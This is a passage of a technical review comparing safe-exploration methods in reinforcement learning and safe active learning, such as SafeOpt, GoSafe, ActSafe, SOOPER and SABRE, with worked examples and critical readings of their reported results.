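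The example of eight states in a row, with a ledge between states 2 and 3, shows how forward invariance and returnability differ. An agent that has climbed down the ledge can move back and forth between states 3 and 4 forever without entering the unsafe state 5. The step down therefore satisfies forward invariance, at least once the agent knows the transition rule well enough, but it violates returnability because the agent could never get back to its seed at state 0. Returnability to a set where the agent can remain is the stricter condition, since an agent that can always return safely to such a set can also stay safe forever.

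Yang and colleagues don't require the agent to be able to return, because they assume that it can start a run in any state. It can't end a run early to avoid an accident, so it must be able to stay safe forever. The trolley example also relies on restarts. The winch only pulls inwards, so the agent can observe a pull from position 2 only by starting there. Without restarts, an agent that stepped off the ledge could never again try a move in states 0 to 2, so it could no longer explore the whole zone as the algorithm requires.

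The largest feasible zone can also have several separate parts. In the ledge example, states 6 and 7 form one such part, since an agent that starts there can keep moving between them. Yang and colleagues expect exploration to fill only the part where it begins, unless the agent restarts in another part.

An engineer can also build forward invariance into the available actions before learning starts. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) gives a quadcopter a small library of hover controllers that keep it in a safe set no matter how the learner switches between them. The learner's choices therefore affect performance but not safety. However, the proof uses a fixed model of the quadcopter, so it assumes much of what an agent with an unknown transition rule would have to learn.

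### Results on three control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm in three simulations: a vehicle speeding up and slowing down along a line, a pendulum, and a unicycle that must steer around an obstacle. The table shows how much the algorithm found of the largest zone that is feasible under the true transition rule.

| Task | Rounds | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8 | 100% |
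| Pendulum | 14 | 52.05% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

The vehicle had 41 possible positions, 31 speeds and five levels of acceleration. When it was at the edge of its range and moving inwards at full speed, its only feasible action was to brake as hard as it could. The agent found the whole zone without an exact model. When exploration ended, each pair outside the true zone still had 5.6 wrong next states on average.

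Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the shortfall on the pendulum, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The agent may have reached the limit of what it could safely explore, or the simpler test may have left too many impossible outcomes in the model.

The results depend heavily on L. For the vehicle, the true constant is 1.73. Raising L to 1.90 increased the number of rounds to ten, but the agent still found the whole zone. At 2.00 it found only 1.08% of the zone. For the pendulum, raising L from 3 to 4 reduced the share found from 52.05% to 8.55%. The trolley example fails in the same sudden way between L = 2 and L = 3, where the first new position can no longer pass the test.

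Yang and colleagues advise engineers to start with a high value of L and lower it until the agent finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true constant. This advice is hard to follow when the true constant is unknown. A value that is too low also gives a large zone, so the engineer may not notice the mistake until the agent leaves the truly safe region.

The agent also needs enough initial knowledge. In the default vehicle test, it knew the exact transition rule near the centre. Without this knowledge, it found 0.04% of the zone. No run broke a safety limit, but the researchers had built each initial set of possible outcomes around the true next state. For a real machine, they suggest building these sets from plausible ranges for quantities such as mass and friction, or from confidence intervals based on earlier data. If the true outcome lies outside such a set, the guarantee may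 fail.

### Certifying whole policies

Checking every state and action is impractical for most robots. Three other methods for unknown dynamics instead certify a whole policy or control sequence, run it for a limited time, and reset the system before the next run. They come from *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). The table compares them with Yang and colleagues' method and with CoLSafe-MDP, whose agent knows the transition rule.

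| Method | Unknown | Known at the start | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | transition rule | safety limits, L, possible next states | no violation, if the model contains the truth |
| As and colleagues | transition rule | reward, cost, some safe policies, bounds on how F varies | expected total cost within budget in every episode; near-optimal policy in finite time |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | random dynamics | safe and reset regions, one safe control that allows a reset, smoothness bounds | required probabilities of safety and reset; accurate model of the certified controls |
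| Wendl and colleagues | transition rule | a cautious fallback policy, bounds on how F varies | expected total cost within budget in every episode; average loss of reward shrinks |
| Murali and colleagues | safety and reward | transition rule, L, safe seed states | every visited state safe; near-optimal policy in finite time |

Except for that of Yang and colleagues, these guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty.

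#### ActSafe

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, treats policies much as SafeOpt treats inputs. In its practical form, it certifies a policy if the expected total cost stays within the budget under the worst transition rule that fits the data. The agent then runs the certified policy that should take it through the most uncertain states and actions. As the data narrow the range of possible transition rules, the algorithm can certify more policies. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches from seeking uncertainty to maximising reward.

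The budget limits an expected total, so the guarantee is weaker than a limit at every step. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration on each of two simulated systems, a pendulum and a pole hinged to a cart. The agent then used what it had learned to swing the pendulum or pole upright. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs, but it ended with a higher reward.

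For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with neural networks. An untrained network can't be used to certify safety, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data with no safety requirement. After that, it still broke the limits, but much less than the methods it was compared with. The theorem doesn't cover these experiments. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for the same guarantees as ActSafe: a cost limit in every episode, a finite number of episodes and a near-optimal final policy.

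#### Runs that must end where a reset is possible

Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider systems that can be reset only from some states. A chemical reactor, for example, may allow a reset only early in a batch, before an irreversible reaction has begun. Their learner certifies a control sequence and stopping time only if the system will probably stay in the safe region and probably end in a region where a reset is possible. It runs the most uncertain certified option many times and updates its estimates.

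Choosing a control resembles safe active learning, because any certified control can follow any other. The reset condition is a form of returnability that applies at the end of each run instead of in every state along the way.

The safety condition applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole run can be higher than the risk permitted at any one time. The proof also needs a great many runs. For smooth enough systems, the number of repetitions it allows for each control grows with the cube of the number of controls, so ten times as many controls would need a thousand times as many repetitions of each.

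The method was tested on a simulated vehicle in a square area with a patch of strong random disturbance. Each run had to end within 2.5 units of the centre. After 1,000 rounds, the mean squared error between the predicted safety of controls and estimates from simulation was 0.70 when the method required a probability of at least 0.9 for both safety and reset, 0.37 when it required 0.5, and 0.0023 with no requirement.

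An error of 0.70 is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. It probably arose because the test included controls far from any the cautious learner had tried, for which the model predicts values near zero. These predictions don't compromise safety, because the learner rejects those controls, but they show that it had learned little outside the certified set. The whole procedure took less than 32 minutes of computing.

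#### A fallback policy

Wendl and colleagues start with a policy that is safe but performs poorly, which an engineer might get from a simulator or old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try something better as long as it could still fall back on this policy and finish the episode within budget.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 15 and the estimate is 8. The total is 23, so the agent may take the action. If the cost so far later rises to 18 and the estimate is still 8, the total is 26, so the agent switches to the fallback policy. (The real calculation discounts later costs.) The earlier checks ensure that the fallback policy can still keep the expected cost within budget.

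The agent practises in a learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would have earned, which gives it a reason to find policies that earn more without triggering the fallback. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it can learn the transition rule while doing its task. ActSafe, by contrast, ignores reward during its first stage and may perform very badly until that stage ends.

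In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and matched or outperformed every other method that also did so. Wendl and colleagues then tested it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the car kept to the limit and ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward. This is the section's only test on a physical machine, and it supports the method more strongly than another simulation would. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems open: keeping particular states safe with high probability, and learning from one continuous run without resets.

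#### When the agent already knows the transition rule

CoLSafe-MDP has no such resets, but its agent knows where every action leads. It can therefore check reachability and returnability with a graph search and needs data only about safety and reward. This is a large part of why it needs little computation. A new reading of safety or reward affects only nearby states, whereas a new observation of F can change the possible outcomes of many state-action pairs, and through them the feasibility of distant states.

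After exploring, the agent maximises reward inside the visitable set. Murali and colleagues prove that its policy comes within 2b/(1 − γ) of the best total reward in the safe space, where b is the required accuracy and γ is the discount factor. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 20, which is fairly loose if each step earns at most 1 point, since the largest possible total is then 100.

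On the Martian map, the learned policy earned an average of 0.981 points per step, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP with its second stopping test. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states against 674, but a grid of 40 by 40 squares has only 1,600 states, so 1,979 can't be a count of squares. Comparing certified states also favours CoLSafe-MDP, because SNO-MDP's stopping test is meant to end the expansion of the safe set early.

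## Cases that sit between the two problems

Many tasks mix the two problems. For example, ActSafe and SOOPER each run a whole policy and then reset the system, so any policy can follow any other, even though every run passes through many states. Two questions help to sort such tasks: does one query limit which queries can come next, and can the learner leave a bad state?

### Tuning a drone between flights

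Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The drone had to move one metre and stop. At every control step, the controller asked for a tilt of

k₁ · (position − target) + k₂ · speed

and the learner had to find the best values of the two gains, k₁ and k₂.

Within a flight, the problem is sequential. A flight lasts five seconds, or about 350 control steps, and each step starts from the state where the last one ended. But the learner picks only two gains for the drone before each flight and gets one score for the whole flight. Since every flight starts from about the same place, the learner can try any pair of gains after any other. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the differences in starting position as noise in the score.

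A pair of gains counted as safe if its score was above a threshold. The threshold was meant to be slightly below the score of the starting gains, but the printed formula puts it slightly above, which must be a slip. This tests safety indirectly. An unstable drone usually scores much worse over a long enough flight, but gains that scored well would count as safe even if the drone narrowly missed a wall.

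The learner had 10,000 pairs of gains to choose from, including some that were certain to crash the drone. It started from a safe pair that performed poorly and used intervals of two standard deviations instead of a Lipschitz constant. To find expanders, it added an imaginary reading at the upper end of a pair's interval and checked whether any new pairs would then count as safe under the model.

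The first few flights stayed close to the starting gains. Later ones spread over the safe region and then concentrated around the best pair. After 30 flights the drone moved quickly and smoothly to its target, and no flight had scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the pair whose predicted score was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable. The experiment shows the method can work on a real machine, but 30 flights are too few to measure a small failure rate.

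### When the reset is missing

Suppose a drone starts 3.5 metres from a wall, and one pair of controller gains makes it overshoot each one-metre target by 0.6 metres before it settles. If every flight starts from the same spot, the drone never gets further than 1.6 metres. If each flight starts where the last one ended, the drone reaches 1.6 metres, then 2.6, and hits the wall on the third flight.

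If a drone isn't reset between flights, the same pair of controller gains can be safe from one starting position and unsafe from another. The learner then faces an MDP whose states are the starting positions and whose actions are the pairs of gains. The learner also needs a flight that brings the drone back.

A crash can make a reset impossible too, which is why SafeOpt must avoid unsafe gains altogether. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that SafeOpt assumes nobody can intervene once a run has begun. On a robot, a computer can monitor the state during the run and switch to other gains before anything breaks. Their algorithm uses this in three stages:

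1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. It learns which gains are safe from which other starting states. These become the backups.
3. It tries gains that it has not certified. If the system gets to the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work, the algorithm switches to that backup.

In the example with eight inputs, SafeOpt could never try inputs 6 and 7, because an unsafe input lay between them and the inputs it knew were safe. There, merely trying an unsafe input counted as a failure. If a backup can rescue the run, the learner can try inputs beyond the unsafe one. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best gains overall only if a run with those gains stays within the region where the learner has backups.

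Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real pendulum that a motorised arm has to keep upright. After 20 runs of the first stage and 100 of the second, the learner began to search everywhere. It had to interrupt most of these later runs, but it eventually found a second safe region with slightly better controller gains, and the pole never fell. A method that allowed failures found similar controller gains in 28 runs with 10 failures on one attempt, and in 18 runs with 7 failures on another. GoSafe avoided failures but needed many more runs, and its improvement over SafeOpt was small.

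GoSafe can choose any controller gains between runs, as in function learning, but during a run it must stay in states from which it can recover, as in an MDP. It also needs more than an ordinary reset, because its second stage starts runs from different states.

Some conditions change between runs regardless of what the learner does. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) considers controllers whose reward and safety depend on both the chosen parameters and an outside context, such as the load a drone carries. Resetting the drone's position doesn't reset its load, so parameters that were safe in one run may be unsafe in the next. For this comparison, the problem still doesn't count as an MDP as long as the learner's choices don't affect the context.

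### Steering an engine along a path

Schillinger and colleagues returned their fuel system to one fixed setting after every measurement, so that they could treat the problem as learning an unknown function. In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong have to keep changing the settings, because they want to model how the rail pressure responds to those changes.

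The learned function takes recent settings as well as current ones. For the fuel system, its seven inputs are the engine speed now and at each of the last three steps, and the actuation signal now, one step ago and three steps ago. The learner can choose the next speed and signal, but the past values are fixed. This makes the task an MDP with a known, deterministic transition rule. The state is the list of recent settings, and each action adds a new setting and drops the oldest.

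A setting that is safe to hold can be unsafe to reach in one step. For example, suppose the pressure equals the current setting plus twice its last change, and it must not exceed 10. A steady setting of 8 is safe. But going from 6 straight to 8 gives a pressure of 8 + 2 × 2 = 12, while going through 7 gives 9 and then 10, which stays within the limit.

Zimmer and colleagues let the learner plan one short ramp at a time. Each ramp begins where the last one ended, so the learner chooses only its end point. A ramp is allowed if the probability that all its points are safe is above 1 − α. This joint condition is stricter than applying the same threshold to each point separately.

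The learner picks the most informative of the allowed ramps. The measure analysed in the paper is the determinant of the predicted covariance matrix, which accounts for overlap between readings. Two points with a variance of 1 each give a determinant of 1 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9. The sum of the variances is 2 in both cases.

The method has no return condition, so a ramp could be safe along its whole length and still end where every further ramp is too risky. On the fuel system, the automation interrupts a ramp when the pressure passes its limit, which lets the learner leave a bad state. A machine without such a cut-off would need an extra check.

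Overlooking the starting point led to an error in the original theory. One theorem stated that the learner's average uncertainty shrinks along any sequence of ramps. The proof assumed that the learner always chooses the most uncertain ramp, but it can choose only among ramps that begin where it is. The corrected theorem covers only ramps that start at the same points as the learner's own. The original proof would have been sound for an engineer who can choose any input at any time.

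In a simulation, the learner modelled the function and covered the safe region faster than a learner that picked allowed ramps at random. On the fuel system, it planned 250 ramps after 25 initial ones near a setting an expert had chosen. Under the safety theorem, a total risk of 5% over 250 ramps requires α = 0.0002, but the comparison on the fuel system used an α of at least 0.5, for which the theorem does not guarantee safety.

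### Checking the safety of a whole path

A small α is hard to use because the usual method is to draw random curves from the Gaussian process and count how many become unsafe somewhere. If the true probability of becoming unsafe is 0.001, estimating it to within about 10% takes around 100,000 curves, and the learner has to repeat this for every path it considers.

The bound that Tebbe and colleagues prove in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* avoids counting such rare events. Let Z be the uncertain safety value at a point on the path and μ its predicted value, which must be positive along the whole path. They rescale the error to

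X = (μ − Z) / μ

so that the path is unsafe only if X reaches 1 somewhere. Let m be the median of the highest value of X along the path, and s the largest standard deviation of X at any point. If m is at most 1, then

P(path is unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With m = 0.25 and s = 0.2, the bound is about 0.00009. The learner still has to estimate m from random curves, but a median takes far fewer of them than a rare event. For a path with only one point, m is 0 and the bound equals the exact probability used in pointwise safe active learning.

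The bound can reject a safe path, so the best version of the method uses it only to accept paths. This version also counts unsafe curves and stops as soon as the answer is clear. The table shows averages over ten runs on the engine example, with α = 0.001 and the same running time for each method.

| Method | Paths explored | Model error | Settings classified correctly | Unsafe training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
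| Fixed number of curves | 12.5 | 11.72 | 49.8% | 1.2 |
| Counting with early stopping | 94.9 | 11.54 | 56.0% | 6.1 |
| Bound | 131.1 | 11.07 | 61.1% | 7.8 |
| Bound and counting | 134.3 | 10.92 | 61.6% | 10.8 |

The combined method explored almost eleven times as many paths as the usual one, but its model error was only 7% lower. Some of the difference in speed arises because the usual method was set up very cautiously. Going by the settings Tebbe and colleagues give, it drew about 3.3 million curves for each check. Early stopping alone accounts for most of the extra paths.

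The last column is more worrying because it shows an average of 10.8 unsafe points across 134 paths. If the model were right, and each path had a risk of at most 0.001, there should be at most about 0.13 unsafe paths on average. Tightening α from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the number of unsafe points per path by only about a third, from 0.125 to 0.080. The numbers vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that most failures came from errors in the Gaussian process itself, which a better calculation of its tail probabilities can't correct.

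### Asking an expert between episodes

In the cases so far, the learner finds out how safe something is by trying it. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), the agent can instead ask an oracle, a source of correct answers, whether an action is safe. In the paper's example, the oracle is the owner of a cleaning robot. The owner answers only yes or no, and only between episodes, so nobody has to watch the robot while it works.

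The agent can ask about any action in any state it has already observed, including actions it has never taken, so it can learn that an action is unsafe without doing any harm. SafeOpt and SafeMDP can't do this, because they collect data only from the safe side of the boundary. Asking one question doesn't limit what the agent can ask next, but it still has to move around safely to observe new states to ask about.

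Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety functions that must include the true one. It then works as follows:

1. The agent finds the policies that are safe under every candidate that fits the answers so far.
2. Among these, it looks for a policy that often visits states where the candidates disagree.
3. It follows that policy for several episodes and records the states it sees.
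4. The oracle labels the disputed actions in those states, which rules out some of the candidates.

The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 several times before it updates the list of safe policies, and goes through the whole cycle once for each step in an episode. Finally, it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

Suppose the robot knows that slopes up to 10° are safe and slopes of 30° or more are unsafe, so the limit is somewhere in between. It stops in front of a 20° slope and later asks its owner whether the slope is safe. If the owner says it is unsafe, the limit must be between 10° and 20°, and the robot has halved its uncertainty without climbing the slope. Five such questions would narrow the range from 20° to about 0.6°, provided the robot comes across a slope near the middle of the remaining range each time.

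This halving is why SABRE needs few labels. To cut the permitted gap between the agent's reward and the best safe reward in half, it needs at least twice as many episodes, but only a roughly fixed number of extra labels. GoOSE instead saves effort by checking only what another algorithm suggests. Bennett and colleagues considered a similar shortcut, in which the agent pursues reward and asks for a label whenever it is unsure. They could not bound how fast such an agent would learn, because it does not deliberately try to settle the disputed cases.

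SABRE assumes a known policy that takes a safe action in every state, such as staying still or handing control to an expert. Each episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the agent then starts again. The agent can't get stuck for good, so SABRE doesn't check whether it can return.

These assumptions guarantee with certainty, rather than with high probability, that the agent never takes an unsafe action. But the guarantee fails if the true safety function is not among the candidates, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. It also fails if the owner gives a wrong answer.

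The experiment with SABRE used a small simulated problem in which one path gave high rewards but taught the agent about safety slowly, and another gave low rewards but taught it quickly. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, the agent took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy. It asked about only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. The result mainly confirms the theory, because the problem was built to favour learning about safety first and the candidate safety functions included the true one.

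A simulator may take the expert's place when no expert is available. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) considers robots whose motion engineers can simulate, although they can't write down which states lead to failure. The method approximates the missing safety labels. It may label a safe state unsafe, but must never do the reverse.

### Measuring only along the way

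The fourth case is the opposite, with restricted movement but no danger. In *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022) estimate an unknown function of the states and actions in an MDP with a known transition rule. The learner chooses a policy, follows it for one episode, and gets a noisy reading at each state it visits. One of their examples is a drone that surveys a tree species and has to return to its starting point after each flight.

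Classical experimental design is about how to divide a fixed number of measurements among the possible experiments. Suppose there are three sites, A, B and C, and the squared error at a site is 1 divided by the number of readings there. If the learner can place 12 readings freely, four at each site is best, and the total squared error is 0.75. Now suppose the readings come from flights that each pass over A and then over either B or C. Six flights also give 12 readings, but six of them are always at A. The best split of the other six is three each for B and C, which gives a total squared error of 0.83.

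Mutný and colleagues simplify the planning by observing that the error depends only on how often the learner visits each state and takes each action there. The learner can therefore plan with these frequencies instead of with all possible paths, which grow exponentially in number with episode length. Their algorithm, Markov-Design, rewards each state according to how much further visits would reduce the error. It solves an ordinary MDP with these rewards, flies the drone, and updates the rewards based on where the drone actually went.

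The update matters because a fixed policy can, by chance, repeat the same choice too often. If the learner in the example tosses a coin before each flight to choose between B and C, it flies over each three times only 31% of the time. A split of four and two raises the total error to 0.92. In tests on grid worlds, the adaptive versions approached the best possible design much faster than a fixed policy.

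Another of their examples is a drug study. Each patient is one episode, and the researchers may take blood at most five times, with at least three time steps between samples. Taking a sample now rules out another one shortly afterwards, and the researchers can't go back to an earlier time step. But the next patient starts from the beginning, so a badly timed sample spoils only one episode.

*Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a similar model for optimisation, in which the learner takes readings along paths that follow a known transition rule. Neither method is safe exploration in the sense of Kim and colleagues, because the learner doesn't have to avoid any state for safety. Restricted movement makes learning less efficient, but it does no harm if there is no safety constraint or trap.

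*SaVeR* (2024) studies how to collect data under a safety constraint to estimate how much reward a given policy would earn in an MDP. The agent knows the transition rule but not the rewards or the constraint values. The policy that would collect the best data may violate the constraint, so the agent has to gather informative data with safer policies.

### What decides the classification

The engine study and the tree survey both aim to learn a function, but in both the learner has to travel between the points where it takes readings. The goal of learning a function therefore doesn't determine which of the two problems one has.

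| Case | Does one query limit the next? | How does the learner leave a bad state? | Source of safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone tuning | no, after a reset | it may be unable to after a crash | score of each flight |
| Engine ramps | yes | the automation interrupts the ramp | pressure along the ramp |
| SABRE | questions no, actions yes | a known safe policy, then a new episode | expert |
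| Tree survey | yes within a flight, no between flights | no unsafe states | none needed |

Which problem a case belongs to depends on what counts as a query. An engineer can freely choose which flight to test next, but the options at each control step within a flight depend on the steps before it. To treat a sequential task as function learning, the engineer therefore has to find a unit of work that ends in a reset.

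The reset has to work after every run the learner might make. If it works only from some states, as with the chemical reactor of Brogat-Motte and colleagues, each run must end in one of those states. The reset also has to return the system to the same starting state each time. Otherwise, the starting state becomes part of the input, as in GoSafe. The reset itself must also be safe, so Schillinger and colleagues had to check the settings between their fixed point and each new query.

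The source of safety information determines how close the agent has to get to danger. Murali and colleagues' agent measures safety only at the states it visits, so it has to approach the boundary from the safe side. An expert or a good simulator can reveal dangers the agent has never encountered. But the agent still needs a way back, however good its safety information is.
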